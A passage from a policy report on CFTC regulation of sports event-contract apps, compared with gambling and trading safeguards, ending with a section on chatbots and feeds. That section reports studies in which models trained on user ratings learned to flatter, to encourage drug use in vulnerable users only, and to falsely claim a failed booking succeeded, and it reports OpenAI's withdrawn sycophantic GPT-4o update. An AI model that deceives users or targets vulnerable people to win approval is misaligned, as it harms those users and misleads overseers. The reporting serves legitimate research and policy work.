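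A firm could check for most of the eight signs using records it already holds, though it would need credit data to see unpaid debts. It could then stop sending notifications to customers who show several signs, without judging whether they are addicted. Some of those customers would miss a useful alert about a falling share price, so the firm could let them request specific alerts and stop only the ones they didn't request.

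## Event-contract apps under federal derivatives rules

An event contract on a football game is a financial product under American law, but it works very much like a sports bet for the person who buys it. The CFTC licenses the exchanges that list these contracts, under rules that Congress and the agency developed mainly for businesses and professional traders. Those rules cover manipulation, unfair access and the safety of customers' money, but contain very little about people who can't stop trading.

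### How sports contracts reached every state

Kalshi, a New York company, has held a CFTC license to run an exchange since 2020. A licensed exchange can offer a new contract immediately, without the agency's approval, by certifying that the contract complies with the law, as a Nevada federal court explained in an October 2025 order reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*. Kalshi won a lawsuit against the CFTC over election contracts in 2024 and began listing sports contracts in January 2025.

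A federal license works in all fifty states, so exchanges could sell sports contracts without getting state gambling licenses or paying the taxes that states charge sportsbooks, as Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. Polymarket, which had agreed in 2022 to stop serving Americans, returned by buying a licensed exchange. Robinhood joined as a broker that passes its customers' orders to exchanges. DraftKings and FanDuel launched prediction apps in December 2025 and at first offered sports contracts mainly in states without legal online sports betting. The two companies hold dozens of state licenses, so they have much more to lose than Kalshi from a dispute with state regulators.

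Event-contract apps often accept customers from age 18, while most states require sports bettors to be 21. State regulators, members of Congress, addiction counselors, casino lobbyists and some sports leagues asked for stricter federal rules, according to KEYT. Some wanted the CFTC to raise the minimum age to 21, but its June 2026 proposal did not include that change.

In December 2025, sports contracts reached about $6 billion in volume across 1.55 million customer accounts, according to CFTC figures that Gayed quotes. That is about $3,900 per account, but it is not the average amount staked. Volume can count a contract at its full one-dollar payout even if the buyer paid 10 cents, and volume rises each time someone sells and buys again. Some of the accounts probably belong to professional traders. Gayed's *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (2026)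 puts the whole market at $120.7 billion a month by November 2026. That figure covers more than sports and may count volume differently, so comparing it with the December figure would exaggerate the growth in sports contracts.

### The dispute with the states

Federal law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a licensed exchange, as the CFTC (2026) stressed in a request for comment in March. A swap is a type of derivative. The exchanges argue that a contract on a game is a swap and that state gambling law therefore doesn't apply to it. The states argue that the contract is a sports bet and that regulating gambling has always been their job.

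The statute's wording partly supports the exchanges. It covers events "associated with a financial, commercial, or economic consequence", and a big game has economic consequences for teams, broadcasters and bars. But if those consequences are enough to make a contract a swap, an ordinary sportsbook bet would be a swap too, and the sportsbook would be breaking federal law by selling it off an exchange.

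The CFTC dealt with this problem by excluding licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition, in a rule that took effect on October 19, 2026 (Tupikova's *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*, 2026). The agency also proposed a rule stating that it has exclusive jurisdiction over contracts on sports, politics and culture, which would keep states from regulating them (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). Together, the two rules would treat the same wager as gambling at a sportsbook and as a derivative on an exchange.

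Trial courts disagreed in 2025 about whether to block state action against these companies. A federal judge in New Jersey stopped the state from acting against Kalshi, but a federal judge in Maryland refused to stop that state. The Nevada order went against Crypto.com, another company with a licensed exchange.

The CFTC's position has changed considerably. In September 2025 its staff warned exchanges and brokers about the risk of state litigation over sports contracts (CFTC, *Certain Contract Markets*, 2025). The CFTC withdrew the warning in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026). By August it had told Kalshi in an emergency order that the agency could make the exchange keep trading if a New York court ruling forced a shutdown (O'Boyle, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*, 2026). Kalshi told the federal appeals court in New York that the order showed an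 "irreconcilable conflict" between state and federal law.

In October, states, the NFL and others urged the Supreme Court to take up sports contracts, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026). If the states win, exchanges would probably need state licenses to offer these contracts, which would bring a minimum age of 21 and state self-exclusion lists. If the exchanges win, the CFTC's rules will be the main protection for their customers in every state, including those that have never allowed sports betting.

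### What the CFTC has decided and what it has only proposed

The CFTC took five steps in the second half of 2026 that bear on customers, and only two of them are final rules.

| CFTC action | Status in early December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation rules, July 30 | Proposed | Exchanges that share an owner with brokers or trading firms |
| Letter 26-23, August 12 | Staff advice on existing rules | Bonuses and rewards |
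| Reporting rule, November 23 | Final, applies from January 29, 2027 | Trade reports and traders' identities |
| Retail protection rules, December 3 | Proposed | Advertising, bonuses, credit cards and clearing |
| Public-interest rule, December 4 | Final, takes effect 60 days after official publication | Which contracts the CFTC can prohibit |

The public-interest rule settles an old argument about five subjects listed in the statute: terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful conduct. Congress let the CFTC prohibit contracts involving any of these subjects if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. An earlier CFTC rule appeared to prohibit all such contracts in advance. A second court document in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* presents that interpretation and describes Kalshi's reply that the agency must first decide whether a contract involves one of the subjects and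 then review that contract separately.

The CFTC proposed an explicit ban in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026 (law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). It proposed a case-by-case test that June (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026) and approved the final version on December 4 (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The test essentially matches the reading that Kalshi had argued for.

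Under the final rule, the CFTC first decides whether a listed activity determines how the contract pays out. A contract that pays if one country invades another involves war, but a contract on the price of oil does not, even though a war would move the price. Before prohibiting a contract that involves a listed activity, the CFTC must also decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The June version allowed 90 days for that review.

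The CFTC can therefore prohibit a football contract only if it treats football as gaming and then makes a finding against the contract. The June proposal defined gaming and set limits on microbets and contracts on player injuries, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*. A derivatives regulator has reason to worry about these because one bribed player can decide a single pitch. Microbettors also had very high rates of gambling problems in the survey by Russell and colleagues, which is a separate reason to worry about microbets.

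Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that the agency misapplies the statute and burdens itself with unnecessary procedure. The practical objection is strong because an exchange can list a new contract at once, while the CFTC has to review it and justify a ban. But a blanket ban would also stop contracts that help people manage real risks, and Kalshi's election case showed that courts might not uphold one.

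The test also applies to the contract as a whole, so a contract is either allowed or banned for all customers, even if it entertains most buyers and ruins a few. The CFTC's rules on marketing and incentives govern how the app promotes the contract and to whom.

### What is known about personalization

There is much less public evidence about personalization at event-contract apps than at sportsbooks. Former employees described DraftKings' promotion model in detail, and a London trial revealed Sky Betting's. So far, nothing comparable is public about Kalshi, Polymarket or the newer apps.

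Some of these apps' rewards are visible, and O'Boyle reports that Kalshi has promoted a bonus of "up to $500" whose size is left to chance. If one customer in 100 received $500 and the rest received $5, the bonus would cost about $10 per customer. In the FCA's experiment, a prize draw worth a tenth of a penny increased trading by 12%, so the chance of a large prize may be more persuasive than its average value suggests.

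In Letter 26-23, CFTC staff warned exchanges about secret discount codes, informal VIP perks, early access to products and retention bonuses offered selectively. An exchange could use a churn model to choose who gets those bonuses. Staff had found problems in some of the incentive filings they reviewed, but the published accounts of the letter don't link these practices to particular companies. The warnings therefore show which practices staff saw as risks, but not how common those practices are.

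Information about notifications and feeds is harder to find. Apps have more to notify customers about with an event contract than with an ordinary bet, because the contract's price keeps changing and the customer can sell at any time. In Moss's study, Robinhood customers traded 25% more right after alerts about large moves in share prices. No public evidence shows whether alerts about event contracts have the same effect, or whether the apps use a customer's past trades to choose the contracts in their feed.

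Exchanges also sell parlays, which they call combination contracts. In December 2025, 145,000 accounts traded $545 million of these, according to CFTC figures quoted by Gayed. That was about 9% of the volume in sports contracts, whereas parlays made up 32% of the money staked with New Jersey's sportsbooks in 2025. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but combinations were probably still a smaller share of the business on exchanges. They deserve attention because parlays are so profitable for sportsbooks. Another ordinary customer is also unlikely to be offering the other side of a particular four-outcome combination, so the buyer usually depends on a professional firm for a price.

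DraftKings and FanDuel also hold years of betting records on their sportsbook customers. It isn't publicly known whether they use these records to promote event contracts. A regulator could ask them, and could also ask whether customers who have self-excluded from the sportsbook still receive offers from the prediction app.

### Does an exchange profit when customers lose?

Event-contract companies often argue that a bookmaker wins what its customers lose, while an exchange only matches traders and has no stake in who wins. This is true of a single trade on an independent exchange, but less so over a year of a customer's trading, because the fees add up.

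An exchange that charges a fee per contract earns more when people trade more. Suppose a customer buys 100 contracts at 50 cents each, for $50, and the fee is one cent per contract. Holding them until the game ends costs $1 in fees. Selling and buying back during the game, for a total of ten purchases and ten sales at around the same price, costs $20 in fees, or 40% of the original stake. The exchange earns 20 times as much whether or not the customer's bets lose, but the fees are themselves a loss to the customer.

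An ordinary customer may also lose because someone more skilled is on the other side of the trade. Market makers are firms that continually offer to buy and sell at slightly different prices. If a team's real chance of winning is 60%, a market maker might sell the contract at 62 cents. With a one-cent fee, the customer pays 63 cents for something worth 60 on average, a loss of 4.8%. A sportsbook keeps a similar share of a standard bet, about 4.5%, but on the exchange most of the customer's loss goes to the market maker.

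Some customers do better than this because they wait for a better price or are good at predicting games. Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, so traders as a group lose exactly what the exchange collects in fees. If professional firms make a profit after fees, the other traders together lose that profit plus the total fees.

Exchanges have the records to calculate how much each kind of customer gains or loses. British providers of contracts for difference (CFDs) must publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lose money, but the CFTC has no equivalent requirement for event contracts. The new reporting rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). If the data cover ordinary customers, the CFTC could use them to separate professional firms from the public and publish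 each group's results.

The companies' argument is weakest when the exchange and the market maker have the same owner. Kalshi has had a trading affiliate that makes markets on its exchange. In the earlier example, an independent exchange keeps the customer's one-cent fee and the market maker keeps the two cents above fair value. If one company owns both, it keeps all three cents, and its position is close to a bookmaker's.

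CFTC staff wrote in Letter 26-23 that arrangements benefiting an affiliated market maker raise heightened concerns about conflicts of interest and unfair treatment, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026). The July proposal would set minimum standards for companies that combine an exchange with a clearing house, a broker or a trading firm. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the CFTC accepts that new products may need such combinations, so it proposes to manage the conflict rather than forbid it. The CFTC (2026) gave the public 60 days to comment.

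Market makers may also get better trading conditions. O'Boyle reports that in 2025 Crypto.com submitted a rule change that would delay most traders' orders by three seconds but let market makers trade in real time. The purpose was to stop people at the stadium from trading on what they had just seen, which is a real problem for anyone quoting prices. But three seconds is a long time during a game, and the delay would also apply to customers watching at home.

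An exchange is still better than a bookmaker for skilled traders, because it has no reason to cut their maximum stakes. This helps few people with gambling problems, because they rarely win enough for a bookmaker to limit them.

### Why bonuses are harder to fund on an exchange

On a call with investors, Peter Jackson, who runs FanDuel's owner Flutter, complained of "the inability to offer generosity through an exchange platform". He argued that the market maker would effectively have to pay for a bonus but can't be confident of getting that customer's next bet.

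A $100 bonus bet costs a sportsbook about $45, which it recovers from roughly $1,000 of new stakes. In the same example, an exchange that keeps only the customer's one-cent fee on a 63-cent purchase would need about $2,800 of purchases to recover $45, or half that if it also charged the market maker the same fee. A company that owned both the exchange and the market maker would need about $950, because it would keep all three cents.

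Common ownership could therefore make it profitable for an exchange to offer sportsbook-style promotions and to use a promotion-response model to decide who gets them. The CFTC is treating affiliated market makers mostly as a fair-trading issue, but they also affect how much marketing customers receive.

### The August advisory on incentive programmes

An exchange that wants to pay rewards has to file the terms of the programme with the CFTC. Letter 26-23 sets out what staff expect in these filings. It explains how staff read the existing obligations but, as Chmiel (2026) notes in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, doesn't create new ones. Staff asked exchanges to review their earlier programmes and file any amendments by September 14.

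Each filing should set out the programme's purpose, duration, products, rewards and eligibility rules. Rewards should follow disclosed, objective criteria. Staff are wary of "risk-free" trades and unlimited rebates, which can amount to a guarantee against loss, and of prizes that depend on pure chance. If an exchange changes the rewards or who can get them, it has to file again, which starts a new 10-business-day review.

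Staff also want each exchange to identify the kinds of trading its rewards might encourage and monitor for them. Their main concern is wash trading, in which people trade with each other or themselves to make a market look busier. A bonus for reaching a certain trading volume gives people a reason to do this.

The same bonus can lead an honest customer to trade more than they intended. Suppose an exchange pays $50 to anyone who buys 10,000 contracts in a month, and a customer has reached 9,000 on the last day. Another 1,000 contracts at 62 cents would cost an average of $30 in fees and worse-than-fair prices, so the customer expects to gain $20. But the purchase puts $620 at risk on a game the customer had no other reason to trade. A wealthy trader may not mind that risk, but someone already chasing losses could end the month with a much larger loss.

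An exchange's system for spotting suspicious trading could look for this too. It already has to identify customers who trade heavily just before a bonus threshold, and it could also check whether they deposited several times that night. Larsen and colleagues describe the advisory as covering only market abuse.

### Equal access and individually targeted bonuses

The equal-access principle conflicts with how sportsbooks use promotions. An exchange could hardly describe a score like DraftKings' as a disclosed, objective criterion, because it combines dozens of inputs and changes every week. Staff also wrote that "selectively offering retention bonuses" is likely to exclude people in violation of the CFTC's core principles.

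Even training a model to predict how customers respond to promotions could be difficult, because that usually means withholding offers from some customers at random. CFTC staff listed "randomized rewards programs" among their concerns. They probably meant prize draws, but it is hard to see how an exchange could run undisclosed experiments with its bonuses while giving everyone impartial access.

The CFTC's approach to bonuses could therefore restrict personalization more than most US states' gambling laws do, although it aims to keep the market fair rather than to protect people with gambling problems.

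The CFTC's principle of equal access would not obviously prevent an exchange from offering bonuses to customers who have stopped trading. For example, an exchange could announce that anyone who hasn't traded for 14 days will get $20 after depositing $100. The offer's terms would be public, objective and open to all, but they would reward people for coming back after a break, including those who were trying to stop. Massachusetts bans its sportsbooks from basing offers on a period of inactivity.

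Brokers are another likely gap. The advisory is addressed to exchanges, and staff told them to consider whether a reward paid through a broker or affiliate is really part of the exchange's own programme. A bonus that a broker designs and funds itself may not be. The advisory also concerns rewards, so an app that sends one customer three notifications a day and another thirty isn't offering unequal incentives in the advisory's sense.

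Requiring equal access could make it harder to protect customers. British operators must stop giving bonuses to customers who show strong signs of harm, which means treating customers differently because of their behavior. An exchange that wanted to do the same should be able to write the exclusion into its criteria, for example by denying bonuses to anyone who has taken a cooling-off period in the past 90 days. The CFTC could remove any doubt by stating that such exclusions are acceptable.

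### The December 3 proposal

The retail protection proposal would turn some of this advice into binding rules. It would restrict "risk-free" bonuses, undisclosed promotions by influencers, bookmaker-style displays of odds and funding by credit card, according to Gayed. The CFTC presented it as a response to the growing number of retail customers in its markets (Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections*, 2026). The proposal is not in force, and the agency can change or drop any part of it after the comment period.

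Limiting credit card use would probably do the most to help people with gambling problems, because it would make trading with borrowed money harder. They could still borrow elsewhere, but that takes longer than using a saved card during a game.

The CFTC's proposed rules would make exchanges liable for marketing that third parties do for them, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges* (2026). Hing and colleagues found that betting affiliates typically earn a share of the losses of bettors they recruit. If event-contract companies pay affiliates based on how much customers trade, liability would give exchanges a reason to check what those affiliates promise.

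The proposed limit on displays of odds would favor prices in cents, which are clearer than American odds but also make a bet look more like an investment. A contract at 62 cents has to win 62% of the time to break even before fees, and the customer can read that from the price. Few people could work it out from the equivalent American odds of −163. The CFTC had already warned exchanges about American odds in August.

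The proposal also covers direct clearing. In most futures markets, a broker stands between the customer and the clearing house that holds the money, but many event-contract apps have no such broker. In December 2025, Caroline Pham, then the CFTC's acting chair, pointed out that this leaves no firm to protect customers' funds and guard against abusive sales practices, according to Mondo Visione. Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026) describes the CFTC's proposed conditions for allowing direct clearing: a registered broker must sign customers up, and their positions must be fully funded.

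Full funding means that customers can't lose more than they have paid in. This valuable protection may not last for every event contract, because the CFTC also asked about trading on margin (with borrowed money) in its March request for comment. A broker could help by checking who the customer is and following sales rules, but this would do little for someone who passes those checks and starts trading compulsively six months later. Gayed's account of the proposal mentions no duty to look for signs of harm and no national self-exclusion list.

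### Evidence on harm from event contracts

The studies of debt, savings and food after legalization concern sportsbooks. Event contracts share many of the features that could explain those findings, including constant access by phone and outcomes within hours. Customers can also sell before the game ends, much as sports bettors can cash out. Farrell and colleagues found that higher-risk bettors cash out more often. It is reasonable to expect some of the same harm from event contracts, but nobody has yet established how much.

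Any harm from sports contracts will be harder to measure than harm from sportsbooks. States legalized sports betting at different times, so economists could compare states that had it with states that didn't. Sports contracts became available almost everywhere at once, leaving few places to compare. They also complicate new research on sportsbooks. If residents of a state without legal betting are now trading football contracts, researchers who treat that state as unaffected will underestimate the harm from betting.

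Comparing age groups may work better. In most states, people aged 18 to 20 can use event-contract apps but not sportsbooks, while those aged 21 to 23 can use both. Researchers could check whether late payments rose faster among the younger group after January 2025. If 5% of that group started trading and one in ten of those traders fell seriously behind on a debt, the share seriously behind would rise by half a percentage point, which is large enough to detect in millions of credit reports. However, many people that young have no credit record and may lose savings or their parents' money instead.

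A survey using the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) would be quicker. It would need to name event contracts, because people who think of buying them as trading may say they don't gamble.

### Four regimes compared

Each regime has different strengths. British gambling law best protects people already harmed by gambling, because operators must look for harm and act on it, and a single self-exclusion covers every operator. American states do better at keeping out young adults. Exchanges offer fairer prices to skilled customers, and the CFTC's emphasis on equal access would limit targeted bonuses if it became a binding rule.

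The table covers rules in force in early December 2026 unless otherwise noted. The "Retail trading app" category combines British and American rules, which often differ.

| | US state-licensed sportsbook | British gambling operator | Retail trading app | Event-contract exchange | Strongest, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Usually 21 | 18 | 18 | Often 18 | US sportsbooks: they turn away people aged 18 to 20 |
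| Self-exclusion | Required, usually for one state | Gamstop covers every licensed online operator | No shared scheme | No shared federal scheme | Britain's gambling rules: one request covers the whole market |
| Duty to act on harm | Varies; New Jersey lists 10 triggers | Must respond to signs of harm | Britain: avoid foreseeable harm. US: act in the customer's best interest when recommending | None specific to compulsive trading | Britain's gambling rules: operators must look for harm and escalate |
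| Bonuses | Mostly allowed | Allowed within limits, but not for customers with strong signs of harm | Banned for British CFDs, otherwise mostly allowed | Staff advise equal access; binding limits proposed | Britain's CFD ban: it protects customers nobody has flagged |
| Credit funding | Varies; Massachusetts bans credit cards | Credit cards banned | Borrowing allowed, with caps for CFDs | Usually paid in full; credit-card limits proposed | Britain's gambling rules: the ban already covers all operators |
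| Limits | Mostly set by the customer | Slots stakes capped; money check at £150 of net deposits in 30 days | CFD losses can't exceed the account | Losses can't exceed the amount paid in | Britain's gambling rules: they slow losses on slots, though not on sport |
| Personal targeting | Few rules; Massachusetts bans offers based on inactivity or income | Separate opt-ins; no marketing after strong signs of harm | No specific US rule; Britain's Consumer Duty applies | Advice against selective bonuses, but not against targeted notifications | Massachusetts: it restricts the data behind offers to every customer |
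| Price fairness | Same posted odds, but personal boosts and limits on winners | Much the same | Brokers must seek good prices for customers' orders | One market price, and winners can keep trading | Exchanges: prices are open to all, if market makers get no special advantage |

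## Which safeguards could carry over to chatbots and social feeds

Uplift modelling lets a casino find the customers whose losses would rise most in response to an offer. A chatbot or social feed can develop a similar ability without anyone intending to build it. A system trained to increase some user response, such as clicks, time spent or approving ratings, learns what produces that response in different kinds of people. Those who respond most strongly may include people who are lonely, in distress or struggling to stop using the product.

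### Training a chatbot on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

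In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist and wanted support for taking drugs, stealing or being violent. In another, they asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. When every user rewarded the reply they wanted to hear, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the drug use and to claim that the booking had gone through.

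The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and behaved well with almost everyone else, even when the notes didn't state that the vulnerable users were gullible.

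If 20 of every 1,000 conversations come from vulnerable users, a chatbot that encourages drug use in every conversation pleases 20 people and displeases 980. A chatbot that encourages it only in those 20 pleases everyone, so training favors that behavior even though the group is small, as long as something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups.

The experiment had no real users, and the targeting follows partly from how the researchers set up the ratings, so it can't show how many people would reward harmful advice or how clearly they would reveal themselves. It shows that a safety-trained model can learn this targeting quickly without being told to look for vulnerable people. Training on ratings also increased harmful behavior in Gemma-2 models, including one about three times as large.

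Three later papers studied related risks, but none repeated the 2% test on real users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can change what a model tells everyone else. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined models that compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested manipulation on real people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health.

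### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

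Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after finishing the rollout. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI changed several things at once and described its assessment as early, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The case is still good evidence that a model can pass a test of what users like and be bad for some of them, much as a harmful promotion can pass a casino's test of deposits. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, probably because the flattery was widespread. A model that flattered only 2% of users would have been much harder to catch.

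### Evidence from companion chatbots and feeds

Evidence that chatbots harm heavy users is more limited than the evidence on gambling. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, about 1,000 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

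Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). In reply, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The cases may eventually make internal records public, as the Sky Betting trial did, but so far they consist of allegations.

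The cases against social media companies are further along. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 48 states, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*. The deal still needed a court's approval. It ended a federal trial that had begun the week before, so the trial court won't decide whether the apps' design harmed teenagers. New Mexico, which stayed out of the deal, had already taken Meta to trial and won.

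### Seven safeguards and what they depend on

Each safeguard used in gambling relies on something that a chatbot or feed may not have.

| Safeguard | What makes it workable in gambling | Chatbots | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exclusion | Verified identity and a shared register | Workable for one account or feature | Workable for one account or feature |
| User-set limits | Losses counted in money | Can limit time, a poor guide to harm | Can limit time, a somewhat better guide |
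| Duty to act on signs of harm | Known warning signs and a license to lose | Workable for suicidal statements, less so for dependence | Fewer signs to act on |
| No inducements to people at risk | A bonus is separate from the bet | Covers notifications, but hardly flattery | Covers notifications, but hardly ranking |
| Keeping harm data out of marketing | Regulators can list the forbidden data | Difficult, since one conversation serves both purposes | Workable for advertising |
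| Ban on an objective | A model's target is a definite quantity | Easy to evade | More workable |
| Outside audit | A record of every bet and a standard questionnaire | Needs access to training conversations | Needs access to ranking data |

### Self-exclusion and limits

Someone who self-excludes through Gamstop can't easily bet with another licensed British company. A chatbot user can usually sign up again with a new email address, switch to a competitor or run a free model at home. A register like Gamstop would require every provider to check identity documents. Excluded users would also lose far more, because the same chatbot may help them with homework, code and translation.

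A narrower version seems practical. Users could block their own accounts for a month from companion-style conversation or a feed's recommended posts, and the company would refuse to lift the block early. This would need no identity check and would leave the rest of the service available.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would let adults turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, summarizes press reports that the draft also covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong conversations. But if users can turn a feature back on a minute later, this option protects them less than self-exclusion, which lasts for a set period.

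Users also have to find the switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. EDRi had asked in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that features encouraging people to spend time or money be off by default.

The gambling trials support defaults over optional tools, since prompting Finnish slots players to set deposit limits didn't clearly reduce their losses. Under its settlement, Meta will give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day (Kovac, 2026, *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*). A default reaches people who would never open the settings, but this one still allows 14 hours a week and doesn't limit time on other companies' apps.

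A limit on time is cruder than a limit on gambling losses, because time spent is a less direct measure of harm than money lost. Two hours with a chatbot could be exam revision or a conversation that makes a depressed teenager feel worse. Companies could do better by limiting particular uses, such as companion conversations after midnight.

### A duty to act on signs of harm

People often tell a chatbot how they feel, which betting records don't show. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that laws in 12 American states all require a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. Providers usually need the protocol to offer a chatbot in the state, so it works somewhat like a license condition. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require stronger steps when signs of crisis are severe or keep recurring.

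These duties mainly cover emergencies. Someone who chats with a companion bot until 4 a.m. every night and has stopped seeing friends may never mention self-harm. British gambling operators must also respond to weaker signs. A comparable duty for chatbots could use signs such as rising night-time use, repeated failed attempts to cut down, or users saying they can't stop. But researchers have tested these signs less thoroughly than deposits and stakes, and if serious dependence is rare, most flags will be wrong, as with risk-detection models.

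As in gambling, the response should therefore depend on how certain the company is that a user is at risk. California's new chatbot law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An alert could save a life, but if it is mistaken, it could reveal to a violent parent something the teenager had good reason to hide. This safeguard therefore needs a much more accurate detector than a break reminder does.

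Gambling regulators can also threaten to revoke a company's license, which is a strong deterrent. Most chatbot providers need no license, but New York's latest law allows penalties that are nearly as strong. Courts can order a company that breaks the law to shut down its chatbot and destroy data, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and protects only children.

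Companies may be able to avoid such duties if their products fall outside the laws' definitions. Most of the 12 laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought wording that exempts some of their key products. A general assistant can become a companion if someone uses it that way, so a law based on how people use a chatbot would protect users better than one based on how the company markets it.

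### Inducements and sensitive data

A sportsbook can stop a customer's bonuses without changing the bets it sells, and a chatbot company can turn off notifications, streaks and points just as easily. Ten of the 12 state laws give minors extra protection, generally including measures against points or other rewards for using the chatbot. Adults get much less protection. The British approach would go further by requiring companies to stop sending prompts to anyone who showed strong signs of harm, whatever their age.

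In a chatbot, the reply itself may be the inducement. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies replies that steer people toward longer or repeated conversations as a form of manipulation. New York's law bans flattery toward children and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. Praise for a good essay and praise meant to keep a child chatting can be worded the same way. A ban on urging users to stay after they say goodbye would be narrower, but compliance would be much easier to check.

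Massachusetts limits the data that sportsbooks can use for promotions. A social media company could adopt a similar safeguard by keeping any flag for distress out of the system that chooses ads.

The separation is much harder for a chatbot. Remembering that a user is recently divorced and drinks too much can help it give better advice, but could also help it keep the user talking. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but warns that a model could use knowledge of someone's emotional vulnerabilities to persuade them. Deleting a "vulnerable" label wouldn't help much, since the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues could target people without one. A more realistic rule would let the chatbot use such details in its replies but keep them out of advertising, notifications and the company's choice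 of what to train on.

The Digital Fairness Act would ban some uses of sensitive data, such as health data, for targeted advertising. It would also ban harmful personalized prices if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that companies would not have to process extra data to find out. That protects privacy, but, as in the RTM case, a company can reduce its legal risk by not checking whether customers are vulnerable. The Commission had also considered a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't include it.

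### Banning an objective

A regulator can ban casinos from using models to rank customers by extra losses. Many feeds also rank posts partly by predicting what the user will click or watch, so a regulator could ban predicted viewing time as a target for teenagers' feeds. Companies might switch to a similar target, such as the number of posts viewed, so the rule would need to cover substitutes.

The chatbot cases are harder to address because the training target looked harmless. Williams and colleagues used ratings, as did OpenAI, and companies also need ratings to find bad answers. Neither trained a model to maximize usage time, so a rule against maximizing engagement might not have applied to either system.

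Filtering the ratings is only a partial solution. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead. Mixing in safety examples didn't reduce the harmful behavior by much, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

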